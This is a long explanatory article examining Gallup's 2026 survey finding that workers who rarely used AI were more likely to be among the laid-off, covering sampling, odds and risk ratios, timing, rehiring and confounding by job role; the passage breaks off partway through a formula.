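# Gallup's 2026 finding that workers who do not use AI were more likely to be laid off

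## What Gallup found in June 2026

In June 2026 the American polling company Gallup reported that people out of work because of a layoff had used artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs less than people who still had jobs. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, found that 62% of the laid-off group had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of the employed. The gap was wider in the technology industry, where people who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to be in the laid-off group as people who used it at least monthly.

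The AI in question is mostly chatbots and similar tools. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, an earlier Gallup article by Kemp on the same survey, reports that many employees say these tools help them draft text, summarise information or come up with ideas. In February 2026, for the first time since Gallup began asking, half of American employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year. By August the share was 53%.

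Most of James and Pendell's article concerns downsizing in general. In the first quarter of 2026, 21% of employees said their employer was letting people go, a share that had nearly tripled between mid-2022 and late 2025, while 34% said their employer was hiring. The comparison by AI use, which made the news, takes up a few paragraphs towards the end. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026), published on 18 June, opens by suggesting that AI may be lowering technology workers' risk of layoff. Gallup measured who used AI and who was out of work, which doesn't establish that using AI kept anyone in a job.

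### The survey

The figures come from a survey of US workers that Gallup ran from 4 to 19 February 2026. Kemp reports 23,717 employees. *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, the Spokesman-Review's reprint of Bloomberg's story, puts the total at more than 23,000 workers, "including" 660 who had lost their jobs. The 660 were probably in addition to Kemp's 23,717, who were all employees. Either way, there were about 36 employed respondents for each laid-off one.

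Gallup identified the laid-off group by asking adults without a job whether a layoff was the reason, and 6% said yes. Gallup's "unemployed" very likely includes retirees, students and others who are not looking for work, because 660 people at 6% implies about 11,000 adults without jobs. The 6% also looks far too low for the official definition of unemployment, which covers only people looking for work. The laid-off group includes only people who were out of work because of a layoff when they answered, so someone who lost a job in 2025 and had a new one by February counts as employed.

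Gallup draws samples like this from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup invites people by choosing telephone numbers and postal addresses at random, and nobody can volunteer. This makes the panel "probability-based", meaning that every household has a known chance of selection. Opt-in panels are cheaper, but their members often sign themselves up, sometimes for the rewards. Gallup points out that each person's chance of selection in an opt-in panel is unknown, so the usual calculations of sampling error have no sound basis.

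Gallup invites people at random, but most decline, so those who answer are not a random sample. Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response rate for a short survey of panel members at about 40%. At those rates, roughly four in every hundred people Gallup first approaches answer a given survey, before allowing for members who drop out of the panel over the years.

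Pollsters usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If people under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent's answers count twice as much. Gallup weights by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using targets from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. This corrects imbalances in those traits and in anything closely correlated with them, but Gallup doesn't weight by AI use or job loss. If laid-off people who had kept up with AI were too busy job-hunting to respond, the weights would do little to correct for their absence. There is no particular reason to think this happened, and the design is good for an American poll.

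The small size of the laid-off group is a more definite limitation. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points either way for the full survey of 23,717 employees. The laid-off group has only 660 people, about 36 times fewer. Because the margin of error varies inversely with the square root of the sample size, the margin for this group is about six times larger, so a percentage could be off by roughly five points in either direction. The twelve-point gap between 62% and 50% is well outside that range. Any finer result, such as a breakdown of the 660 by industry, would be based on far fewer people and therefore less precise.

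### How often people used AI

Gallup asked employees how often they used AI in their role. The Common Sense lists the seven possible answers, which ranged from daily to never, with those in between based on the number of times a week, month or year. Laid-off people answered about the job they had lost. BeInCrypto's *AI Holdouts in Tech Face 3 Times Higher Layoff Odds, Gallup Finds* words the question as how often people "use/used" AI at work.

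James and Pendell group workers by how often they use AI at work. They count those who use it once a year or less often as non-users, those who use it a few times a year or a few times a month as infrequent users, and those who use it a few times a week or daily as frequent users. Their text gives the shares for non-users and frequent users. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, gives those for infrequent users.

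| Use of AI at work | Currently laid-off workers | Employed workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI non-users (once a year or less) | 62% | 50% |
| Infrequent AI users (a few times a month or a year) | 16% | 22% |
| Frequent AI users (a few times a week or daily) | 22% | 28% |

Gallup found that 62% of laid-off people were non-users of AI, compared with half of people with jobs. The 62% is easy to misread as the share of non-users who lost their jobs. The heading over this part of Gallup's article is "Workers Who Never Used AI Were More Likely to Be Laid Off", but "never" is slightly inaccurate, because Gallup also counts a person who tried a chatbot once last year as a non-user.

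Among laid-off workers, there were 62 non-users for every 38 people who used AI more often, or about 1.6 to one. Among employed workers, the ratio was one to one. The odds of being in the laid-off group were therefore about 1.6 times as high for non-users as for everyone else, before any adjustment for age, education or industry. This difference is much smaller than the threefold one in the headlines, which applies only to technology workers.

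The raw shares don't show heavy AI use protecting jobs more than light use, as one would expect if using AI protected people's jobs. Infrequent users, in the middle row of the table, made up 22% of the employed and 16% of the laid-off, a ratio of 73%. Frequent users made up 28% of the employed and 22% of the laid-off, a ratio of 79%. With only 660 laid-off people, the two ratios are too close to tell apart, so heavier use could still make a difference. But the visible difference is between people who use AI a few times a year and people who practically never do, and it is hard to see how opening a chatbot every few months could save a job. Such occasional use more plausibly indicates a type of job, one with a computer on the desk and an employer that pays for the software.

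### Technology workers and everyone else

Technology workers, regardless of AI use, made up 13% of the laid-off group and 6% of the employed group. Gallup used a different cutoff for them, comparing people who used AI at least monthly with people who used it less. The predicted probability, a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a person with given traits is in the laid-off group, was about 6% for technology workers who met the cutoff and 18% for those who did not, The Spokesman-Review reports. These are not yearly layoff rates. James and Pendell say the pattern was the same when they compared frequent AI users with everyone else, so the result is less likely to depend on the cutoff Gallup chose.

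The corresponding figures outside technology are 5% and 3%. News reports disagree on what these figures cover. NDTV's *Tech Workers Who Don’t Use AI Regularly Face Triple The Layoff Risk* gives them for "other sectors", but they have also circulated as an average for all industries. NDTV's reading fits Gallup's text better, because James and Pendell contrast technology with "the rest of the workforce". Technology workers are such a small part of the workforce that including them would probably change either figure by less than a percentage point. The gap was therefore around two percentage points for the great majority of American workers.

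James and Pendell write that the link between AI use and layoffs held after they accounted for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff. In effect, the model compares a 45-year-old graduate working in finance who uses AI with a similar one who does not, to see whether the non-user is still more likely to be among the laid-off. Industry matters because AI use varies widely between industries. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks AI use over time, shows 44% of technology employees using AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in most other industries. Without the adjustment, a bad year for one industry could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Time since the layoff is a stranger factor to include, because employed people have no layoff to count from, so adjusting for it can only have distinguished between laid-off workers.

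The list does not include job role, seniority, employer or remote work. Leaving out the last two may have made the gap look smaller than it would be among people with the same working arrangements at the same kind of employer. A quarter of the laid-off had worked fully remotely, against 13% of the employed, and jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs where AI is useful. Kemp also found that employees of organisations that had adopted AI reported staff cuts more often than employees elsewhere (23% against 16%), although they also reported hiring more often. Both patterns would tend to raise AI users' risk of being laid off.

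Other differences have the opposite effect. Jones (2026) reported in a later Gallup article, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, that AI users are more likely to already hold quality jobs. If good jobs are also safer, AI users would appear less often among the laid-off even if the software did nothing for them. Gallup's published percentages are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

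### Gallup's own reading

James and Pendell are more careful than much of the coverage of their work, but not consistently. They write that workers who use AI at least monthly "appear more insulated from layoffs", and that regular users appear better prepared for changes in work. "Insulated" and "prepared" both suggest that using AI helps the worker. Yet in the same closing passage they allow that the gap may reflect differences in skills, the type of role or other factors they did not measure, so AI use may have had nothing to do with it.

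Gallup concludes that the data do not support the story of AI directly displacing large numbers of workers. Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main cause, though Gallup grants that this may understate AI's indirect influence. This is compatible with the finding that workers who do not use AI were more likely to be laid off. An employer can cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI and still cut more deeply among people who do not use it, either by design or because of where those people happen to work.

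Jim Harter, the chief scientist of Gallup's workplace practice, gave Bloomberg two possible explanations without choosing between them. People who use AI often may get more done, or employers may be watching how often their staff use it. Harter thinks watching usage is a mistake because it encourages people to use AI just to appear active. Gallup sells advice on AI adoption, and James and Pendell's article ends with links to it.

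### Association and cause

Gallup found an association between not using AI and being out of work after a layoff, meaning that the two occurred together more often than chance would produce. This association alone does not show that using AI would make a worker less likely to lose their job. Some of the coverage made that causal claim, including HRD's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs*.

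A software company might have a sales team that uses AI every day and technicians who maintain machines and have no use for AI. If the company sold the machines and laid off the technicians, a later poll would show that all the laid-off workers were non-users and all the remaining workers were frequent users. Taking up a chatbot the month before would not have helped a technician, because the type of job determined both who used AI and who was laid off. Statisticians call such a trait a confounder. Controlling for age, education and industry does not remove this one, because the technicians and the sales staff work in the same industry and may well be of the same age and education.

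The cleanest way to rule out confounders is an experiment that randomly gives AI tools and training to some workers, withholds them from others, and counts the layoffs in each group a year later. Gallup surveyed workers at a single point in time, so any argument that not using AI leads to layoffs has to rely on other evidence or on ruling out the other explanations one at a time.

Judging what the finding shows requires knowing what the 18% and 6% are percentages of and how many people each figure is based on. It also requires accounting for when the layoffs happened, because AI use was rising over that time, and for laid-off workers who had already found new jobs and were no longer counted as laid off. AI users and non-users would need to have held comparable jobs, and data that follow the same workers over time should show a similar gap. There should also be some sign that employers consider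 AI use when they choose whom to keep. The reasons workers and companies give for layoffs need to be judged by how much they can prove.

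## Reading the 18% and 6% figures

Gallup's model estimates that in February 2026, about 18% of technology workers who used AI less than monthly were out of work because of a layoff, compared with about 6% of those who used it at least monthly. These are shares at one point in time, and they count only people who either had a job or were out of work because of a layoff. People who had quit or retired are presumably excluded.

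Gallup counted people who were still out of work when they answered, and a fifth of them had lost their jobs more than a year earlier, so neither the 18% nor the 6% is a yearly risk of layoff. To measure that, a researcher would take everyone who had a job on 1 January and count how many were laid off by 31 December. The result can be very different. James and Pendell cite an official count of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. Twelve months at that pace would come to nearly 23 million, or about one for every seven people employed in the US, though some would be firings for misconduct and some people would lose two jobs. Gallup's figures outside technology are only 5% and 3%, largely because most people who lose a job don't stay out of work for long.

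### How headlines changed the claim

James and Pendell wrote that technology workers below the monthly threshold "were three times as likely to have been laid off", which describes the past. Bloomberg wrote in its headline that such workers "face" triple the risk, which sounds like a prediction, and much of the coverage used the same verb. NDTV wrote that they face "an 18% risk of layoff". *AI Literacy Emerges as New Fault Line in Tech Layoffs*, an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, repeats the 18% risk and adds that non-users "will continue to face steep odds".

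Journalists may not be wholly to blame for this. BeInCrypto reproduces a chart it credits to Gallup, with the caption "Tech Workers Who Sit Out the AI Wave Face Triple the Layoff Risk", which may be Gallup's own title.

The 18% would be a forecast only if technology companies kept cutting staff at the same pace and for the same reasons, people took just as long to find new work, and the same sorts of people kept avoiding AI. Gallup did not test these conditions. Even if they held, the figure would be a forecast of how many people would be out of work on a later date, not of the chance of a layoff.

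The subheading of Revell's article makes the comparison "among laid-off tech workers", which cannot be right, because everyone in that group had lost a job. The text also puts anyone who used AI exactly once a month in both the higher-risk and lower-risk groups, because it defines the first as people who used AI monthly or less often and the second as people who used it at least monthly.

### Odds, risks and percentage points

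Gallup's best-known figures for the whole workforce are that 62% of laid-off workers and 50% of employed workers did not use AI. A worker thinking about risk needs to know what share of AI non-users were in the laid-off group, and what share of everyone else. Calculating this requires one more number, the laid-off share of all workers (the laid-off and the employed together). Suppose this is 4%, which turns out to be about right. Out of 10,000 workers, 400 are then laid off and 9,600 employed, and Gallup's percentages divide them as follows.

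| | Laid off | Employed | Share laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI non-users | 248 | 4,800 | 4.9% |
| Everyone else | 152 | 4,800 | 3.1% |

There are three common ways to compare the two rows. The risk ratio is 4.9% divided by 3.1%, or 1.6. The percentage-point gap is the difference between those shares, or 1.8 points. The odds ratio is the number of laid-off people per employed person among non-users (248/4,800) divided by the same figure for everyone else (152/4,800), or 1.63.

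The odds ratio is more practical here because anyone can calculate it from the percentages Gallup published, without the assumed 4%. Dividing 62/38 by 50/50 gives the same 1.63. The risk ratio and the gap in points both depend on the laid-off share. If that share were 2% instead of 4%, the risk ratio would hardly change, but the gap would shrink to about one point.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal when an outcome is rare, but they diverge as it becomes more common. For technology workers, 18% against 6% is a risk ratio of 3, while the odds ratio is 18/82 divided by 6/94, or about 3.4. The "3 Times Higher Layoff Odds" in BeInCrypto's headline is therefore the risk ratio, mislabeled as odds. The error is small and, if anything, understates the difference in odds.

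The "three times" and "12 points" figures describe different results. The 12-point gap comes from all industries, where 62% of laid-off workers use AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of employed workers. The threefold ratio comes from technology workers only, and compares the modelled share out of work among those who use AI less than monthly (18%) with the share among those who use it at least monthly (6%). The technology figures are also 12 points apart, but that gap means 12 extra laid-off people for every 100 workers, while the gap between 62% and 50% corresponds to fewer than two.

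### Who the "unemployed adults" were

The assumed 4% can be tested against Gallup's finding that 6% of "unemployed adults" were out of work because of a layoff. The trade publication HR Dive repeated the 6% without comment, but it is far too low if "unemployed" has its official meaning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people in February 2026 at 7.6 million. Of these, 3.6 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, which is 48%, or eight times Gallup's figure.

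The 6% makes sense if "unemployed" means everyone without a job. The Bureau counted another 104.3 million people who were neither working nor looking for work, so about 112 million people had no job, and 6% of them is 6.7 million. Those 6.7 million laid-off people make up 4.0% of the combined total of laid-off people and the 162.9 million people with jobs.

This is only approximate, because the Bureau counts people aged 16 and over, and Gallup those 18 and over. The Bureau's total also includes the self-employed, while Gallup's employed respondents all work for organisations. But a second check supports the 4%. Applying it to Gallup's 62% and 50% gives risks of 4.9% and 3.1%, which round to the 5% and 3% that Gallup reported outside technology. The match is partly luck, since those two figures exclude technology workers and probably use the monthly threshold.

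The phrase "unemployed adults" is most likely loose wording. In an older daily tracking poll, Gallup calculated unemployment as a percentage of the workforce, as is standard.

The wider definition also affects who is in the laid-off group, and some of the 660 were probably not looking for a job. Gallup's 6% implies 6.7 million laid-off people, nearly twice the Bureau's 3.6 million. Part of the difference may be rounding, but the Bureau leaves out people who have given up looking, and Gallup apparently doesn't. A 62-year-old who lost a job in 2024 and decided to retire early could still tell Gallup they were out of work because of a layoff.

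### Whether the technology figures fit together

The text of James and Pendell's article contains no table of model results, no confidence intervals and no count of technology workers on each side of the monthly threshold. The methods statement on Gallup's AI tracking page describes the panel and the weighting but not the layoff model. The number 660 and the two probabilities became public through Bloomberg. Using rounded percentages and a few assumptions, an outsider can still roughly reconstruct the data Gallup must have had.

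The model is probably a logistic regression, the standard tool for an outcome with two values. It starts from a baseline, adds or subtracts an amount for each trait (age, education, industry, AI use) to get the logarithm of the odds, and converts the total into a probability. In the simplest version, AI use changes the odds by the same factor in every industry. Gallup's probabilities don't fit that version, because the odds ratio is about 3.4 in technology and 1.7 elsewhere, and rounding can't explain the difference. Gallup must have allowed the link between AI use and layoffs to vary by industry, or fitted separate models.

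Two trade reports misdescribed the adjustment. Techstrong.ai's article lists "tenure" among the controls, but Gallup adjusted for time since the layoff, not time in the job. HR Dive reports that the pattern was steady across ages, education levels and industries, but adjusting for those traits doesn't show this. Adjustment produces an average gap among people who share a trait, and the gap could still be large in one industry and small in another, as Gallup says it was.

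The laid-off share for technology workers as a whole has to lie between 18% and 6%, since every technology worker is on one side of the threshold or the other. Technology workers were 13% of the 660 laid-off people, or about 86, and 6% of the 23,717 employed people in Kemp's account of the survey, or about 1,423. The laid-off share in technology would then be 86 out of 1,509, or 5.7%, which is lower than both figures.

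The discrepancy probably comes from using the raw counts, which put the laid-off at 2.7% of the sample, or 2.8% if the 660 laid-off respondents are part of the 23,717. Both are well short of 4%. Roughly 11,000 of Gallup's respondents, about 32%, had no job, compared with 41% of the population in the Bureau's figures. Gallup seems to have interviewed too few people without jobs, and weighting to correct for this would raise the laid-off share to about 4%.

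The reconstruction can then start from an assumed laid-off share for all workers. Multiplying the odds for that share by 13/6 gives the odds in technology. If the assumed share is 4%, the odds in technology are 4/96 × 13/6 = 0.090, or a laid-off share of 8.3%. If a fraction x of technology workers were below the monthly threshold, then 6 + 12x = 8.3, so x is about 0.19. This result depends heavily on the assumed share.

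| Assumed laid-off share, all workers | Implied laid-off share, technology | Implied share of technology workers below the monthly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (raw counts) | 5.7% | Impossible |
| 3% | 6.3% | 2% |
| 4% | 8.3% | 19% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 35% |

In an industry where 44% of workers used AI daily by August 2026, it is believable that about a fifth of technology workers used it less than monthly, but not that only 2% did. Gallup's figures are therefore consistent if the weighted laid-off share was around 4%, though rounding in the 13% and 6% figures alone could move the estimate of a fifth to anywhere between 12% and 27%. Gallup's probabilities also come from a model that adjusts for age and education, so they need not average exactly to the raw share.

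The 18% is less reliable than the ratio of three because it depends on how many laid-off people Gallup reached and how it weighted them. If the weighted laid-off share were half as large, with nothing else changed, the 18% would fall to about 10% and the 6% to about 3%, but the ratio would still be slightly above three. Anyone quoting one of Gallup's technology results would do better to quote the ratio.

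### Whether chance could explain the gap

A threefold difference based on 86 laid-off people could in principle be due to chance. Gallup hasn't said how the 86 were divided, but under the same assumptions (a 4% laid-off share, and a fifth of technology workers below the threshold), about 35 would have used AI less than monthly and 51 at least monthly. Among employed technology workers, about 242 would have used it less than monthly and 1,181 at least monthly.

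The uncertainty in a risk ratio comes mostly from the smallest counts. Statisticians calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is the square root of 1/35 − 1/277 + 1/51 − 1/1,232, or about 0.21. The total numbers of people on each side of the threshold are 277 and 1,232. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. On the ordinary scale, that means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.5, which gives an interval from 2.0 to 4.5.

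Weighting makes this interval wider, because a few heavily weighted people can strongly influence the result. A simple random sample of 23,717 employees would have a margin of error of about 0.64 points, but the Associated Press article *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) gives 0.9 points for this sample. Weighting probably explains the difference, since Gallup's *State of the Global Workplace* (2022) says that its margins take weighting into account. The margin is proportional to the square root of the variance, so weighting has roughly doubled the variance. If it did the same for technology workers, the interval would run from about 1.7 to a little over 5.

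Even the wider interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference. If AI use and layoffs were unrelated in technology, fewer than one survey in a thousand would produce a ratio this large. Chance alone is a poor explanation, but the interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for problems such as missing controls for job role.

Gallup may have singled out technology partly because the gap there looked so wide. Its tracking page divides the workforce into ten industries, and the most striking of ten results is usually partly due to luck. Choosing from ten industries would not be enough to produce a ratio of three if there were no real difference, but it could make a true ratio of two look like three. But Gallup also had a good reason to look at technology workers separately, because they were already over-represented among the laid-off.

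Gallup has good evidence of a gap among technology workers, but only suggestive evidence that the gap is wider there than in the rest of the workforce. Outside technology, layoff rates of 5% and 3% give a risk ratio of about 1.7, which is at the bottom of the wider interval for technology. That ratio also has sampling error, but less, because it is based on about 570 laid-off people. On the same assumptions, the two ratios differ by about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

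## Allowing for when people were laid off and who was rehired

Employed people who answered Gallup in February 2026 described how often they were using AI at that time, but someone laid off in April 2025 described how often they had used it in the job they lost, when fewer people used AI. The laid-off group would therefore contain a larger share of non-users than the employed group even if employers had laid people off at random. The laid-off group also excludes people who had found new jobs by February, so workers who find jobs quickly appear less likely to be laid off than they are.

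### How fast AI use rose

Gallup first asked about AI use at work in 2023, and until 2025 it asked only once a year, in the second quarter. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* covers the period up to spring 2025. Kemp reported later quarters in *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. Gallup's tracking page has the figures for August 2026. The 2024 figures come from *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a Gallup researcher's study of the same panel. That study covers only people aged 20 to 65, and its figures for total use in other quarters are one or two points below Gallup's.

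| Survey | Used AI at least a few times a year | Frequent AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 21% | 11% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 28% | 12% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% |
| November 2025 | 46% | 26% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% |

Workers often changed how much they used AI. Makridis tracked people across surveys and found that about a quarter of AI non-users had become users by the next survey they answered, and that 17.5% of infrequent users and 7% of frequent users had become non-users. When someone loses a job, their answer stays fixed at how much they used AI in that job, while their former colleagues go on taking up AI.

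### What timing alone would produce

James and Pendell report that 80% of the laid-off group had lost their jobs within the past year and 91% within the past two years. These dates and the trend in AI use allow a rough estimate of how many non-users the group would contain if layoffs were unrelated to AI use. In that case, people who lost their jobs in a given month would have used AI about as much as everyone employed that month.

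Drawing a straight line between the 2024 and 2025 surveys puts AI use at about 37% in February 2025. Use then rose to 50% in February 2026, averaging about 44% over those twelve months. The same method gives an average of 31% for the twelve months before that. The remaining 9% of the group lost their jobs before February 2024. For them, 20% is probably a high estimate of AI use, since Gallup found 21% in mid-2023 and some of them may have been out of work for much longer.

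| When the person lost their job | Share of the laid-off group | Estimated AI use at the time | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 80% | 44% | 35 points |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | 11% | 31% | 3 points |
| Before February 2024 | 9% | 20% | 2 points |
| Whole group | 100% | | 40% |

If 40% of the laid-off group had used AI, 60% would have been non-users. Gallup found that 62% were non-users, compared with 50% of employed workers. Timing alone could therefore account for about ten of the twelve percentage points between the two groups.

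This estimate assumes that the layoffs were spread evenly over the past year. They probably were not, because people who lost a job eleven months ago have had longer to find another and leave the group. If people leave at a steady rate that fits the 80% figure, the expected share of non-users falls to 59%. In the most extreme case, where everyone in the 80% lost their job the day before the survey, the expected share would be 55%, and timing would still account for five of the twelve points.

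The same calculation matches Gallup's figure even more closely for frequent AI users. Applying the layoff dates to the last column of the trend table gives an expected 21% or 22% for the laid-off group, and Gallup found 22%. Laid-off people were about as likely to have been frequent AI users as workers in general were at the time of the layoffs.

Correcting for the number of technology workers has the opposite effect, because they are over-represented among the laid-off and use AI far more than most people. In August 2025, 76% of technology workers used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 45% of all employees. The extra technology workers should have lowered the laid-off group's share of non-users by about two points, to 57% or 58%. The remaining four or five points of the gap could have other explanations, including a real effect of AI use, but they are about the size of the laid-off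 group's margin of error.

### The control for time since layoff

James and Pendell adjusted for time since layoff. If the adjustment worked as intended, timing cannot explain their result, and the estimate above applies only to the raw percentages. But the adjustment is hard to make, because employed people have no layoff date to count from, and they do not say how they made it.

If an analyst leaves the value blank for employed people, standard software drops them all from the model, leaving nobody to compare with the laid-off. Entering zero for them instead means that everyone with a value above zero is laid off and almost everyone at zero is employed. The variable then predicts the outcome almost perfectly by itself, and the model cannot produce a reliable estimate for AI use.

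Several methods would work:

- Gallup could keep only recent layoffs, such as those of the past three months, so that both groups describe AI use at nearly the same time. This is simple, but it discards most of the data. At a steady rate of leaving, about a third of the 660 would have lost their jobs that recently, including fewer than 30 technology workers.
- It could compare each laid-off person with people who were employed at the time of the layoff. A worker who lost a job in September 2025 would go up against employees who answered in August 2025. Gallup has run the necessary surveys every quarter since spring 2025.
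- It could turn the model around and predict AI use from whether a person was laid off and, for the laid-off only, how long ago. The model would then estimate the difference in AI use between employed people and someone who lost their job on the day of the survey.

The third method would be a natural way to support the sentence in James and Pendell's article about whether laid-off people are more likely to be non-users. It could not have produced the 18% and 6% for technology workers, because those are probabilities of being laid off and the reversed model predicts AI use. Gallup may have used different models for the two results. James and Pendell list their controls in the paragraph on the whole workforce and do not repeat them for technology. The Spokesman-Review gives age, education and sector as examples of the controls but does not mention time since layoff. Gallup may have adjusted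 the threefold ratio for timing, but nothing it has published shows that it did.

### Timing in the technology industry

If Gallup did not adjust the technology result for timing, timing could explain part of the ratio. AI use in technology was already high by 2025, which limits how far it could rise afterwards and therefore how much timing could explain. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI*, describe an "explosive increase" in the industry between 2024 and 2025, followed by signs of a plateau. Kemp's figures for the end of 2025 also show total use levelling off, rising only one percentage point in a quarter, to 77%.

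But frequent use kept rising. It was 50% in the second quarter of 2025 and in August, then 57% in November. Makridis puts it at roughly 60% in early 2026, with another 22% using AI occasionally. So technology workers who lost their jobs in mid-2025 left when the industry used AI noticeably less than it did by the time of the survey.

Gallup has not published a trend for its monthly threshold, but it has published one for frequent use, and James and Pendell say the pattern was the same with that cutoff. In February 2026, about 40% of employed technology workers were not frequent users, or 0.67 for every frequent user. The odds ratio in Gallup's technology result is about 3.4. For timing alone to produce that ratio, 69% of laid-off technology workers would have to have been below the cutoff when they lost their jobs, or 0.67 × 3.4 = 2.3 for every frequent user.

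The industry's figures were too low for that. Averaged over the year before the survey, about 48% of technology workers were not frequent users. If technology layoffs followed the same dates as other layoffs, that figure would apply to 80% of those laid off. If three-quarters of the other 20%, who lost their jobs earlier, were not frequent users, the share for the whole group would be 53%, for an odds ratio of about 1.7. Even if none of the earlier group had used AI frequently, the share would be 58% and the odds ratio 2.1.

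The result is probably similar at the monthly threshold. Non-users, all of whom are below it, fell from 24% of technology workers in August 2025 to about 18% in February 2026. The odds of being a non-user fell about as fast as the odds of not being a frequent user.

Timing alone therefore does not explain a threefold gap well, though it could explain a good part of it. Dividing the odds ratio of 3.4 by the 1.7 that timing could produce leaves about two. Allowing for chance, the true risk ratio could also be as low as 1.7, which is about what timing could produce even if AI use had no effect.

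### People who had already found new jobs

Counting people who are out of work can lead to a very different conclusion about which group is at greater risk than counting layoffs. Suppose employers lay off 4% of AI users and 4% of non-users every year, but users take three months to find another job and non-users take six. The share of each group out of work at any moment is roughly its yearly layoff rate multiplied by the time out of work in years.

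| | Laid off per year | Time out of work | Out of work at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4% | 3 months | 1% |
| AI non-users | 4% | 6 months | 2% |

A survey like Gallup's would find non-users twice as likely to be in the laid-off group, even though employers had laid off users and non-users at the same rate. Such a survey could also miss a real twofold difference in layoffs. If employers laid off 6% of non-users and 3% of users a year, but non-users found work in two months and users in four, 1% of each group would be out of work at any given time.

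Gallup's laid-off group is missing many people who lost jobs, because most of them find another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people who lost a job they had held for at least three years, whether or not they have worked since. It reports that 3.3 million people lost such jobs between January 2023 and December 2025, and that 66.1% of them were working again by January 2026. Gallup surveyed workers a month later and would have counted those 2.2 million people as employed. It would also have asked about AI use in their new jobs, so someone who started using AI only after being rehired would appear as an employed AI user.

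Gallup's laid-off group over-represents people who stay out of work, because someone who retires after a layoff can remain in it for years, while someone who finds a job in a month soon leaves it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), 17.0% of the displaced men and 14.3% of the displaced women had left the labour force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work. They made up nearly half of those who had no job. Older people also use AI less. Makridis found that the share using it frequently falls by about 0.2 percentage points with each year of age, or four points over twenty years. Gallup's adjustment for age should remove much of this difference, but it would not account for differences in how fast people of the same age find work.

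Long job searches also make the timing problem worse. QOSHE's *Long-term unemployment affects 1 in 4 U.S. job seekers* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 1.8 million Americans had been looking for work for more than six months. The longer people have been out of work, the longer ago they last used AI on the job, and the more likely they are to report not having used it.

Rehiring alone could produce the technology result only if workers who used AI less than monthly stayed out of work about 3.4 times as long as the rest, or ten months instead of three. That is a very large difference between people in the same industry. If timing accounts for an odds ratio of 1.7, these workers would only have to take twice as long as the rest to find work for rehiring and timing together to explain the whole gap.

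Whether they take longer to find work is unknown, because Gallup has not published job-finding rates (the share of unemployed people who find work in a given period) by AI use. O'Brien and Sanders quote Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who says that workers in computer-based jobs with a lot of AI use tend to have skills they can take to other jobs and higher savings. Those skills should shorten a job search, but savings could lengthen it, since a person who can pay the rent for six months has less reason to accept the first offer.

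Gallup could settle much of this with data it may already have. Makridis reports that more than 60% of the workers in the study appear in at least two surveys. Gallup could take everyone who was employed in August 2025, sort them by the AI use they reported then, and use their February 2026 answers to see who had been laid off in between, including those who had since found new work. The workers who were laid off and those who weren't would then have reported their AI use at the same time.

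## Checking whether AI users and non-users held comparable jobs

Following the same workers over time would deal with timing and rehiring, but it would not make the jobs of AI users and non-users comparable. The two groups tend to hold different jobs, and some jobs are easier to lose than others, so job role could be a confounder.

### A company where AI use makes no difference

Suppose a software company employs 975 engineers and a combined 275 recruiters and customer support staff. Nearly all the engineers use AI at least monthly, but only about a third of the others do. The company then stops hiring, which leaves its recruiters with little to do, and outsources some of its customer support. It lays off 4% of the engineers and 24% of the other staff, without considering who uses AI.

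| | Use AI at least monthly | Laid off | Use AI less than monthly | Laid off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 900 | 36 (4%) | 75 | 3 (4%) |
| Recruiters and support staff | 100 | 24 (24%) | 175 | 42 (24%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 250 | 45 (18%) |

Within each role, using AI makes no difference to the risk of being laid off. Across the whole company, people who use AI less than monthly are three times as likely to have lost their jobs, because 70% of them are recruiters or support staff, compared with 10% of those who use it at least monthly. If none of the laid-off workers had found new work yet, a pollster would get the same 18% and 6% that Bloomberg reported for technology workers.

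The example also fits the rough reconstruction of Gallup's technology sample. The company laid off 8.4% of its staff, compared with an estimated 8.3% in the sample, and 20% of its staff are below the threshold, compared with an estimated 19%. These totals therefore can't show whether AI use matters. Adjusting for role would remove the gap in the example.

### How different the roles would have to be

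The example works only because the two roles differ a great deal. Suppose people in the riskier role are k times as likely to lose their jobs as everyone else, and make up a share s of the people below the threshold and a share t of those above it. If AI use has no effect, the risk ratio is:

(1 + (k − 1)s) / (1 + (k − 1)t)

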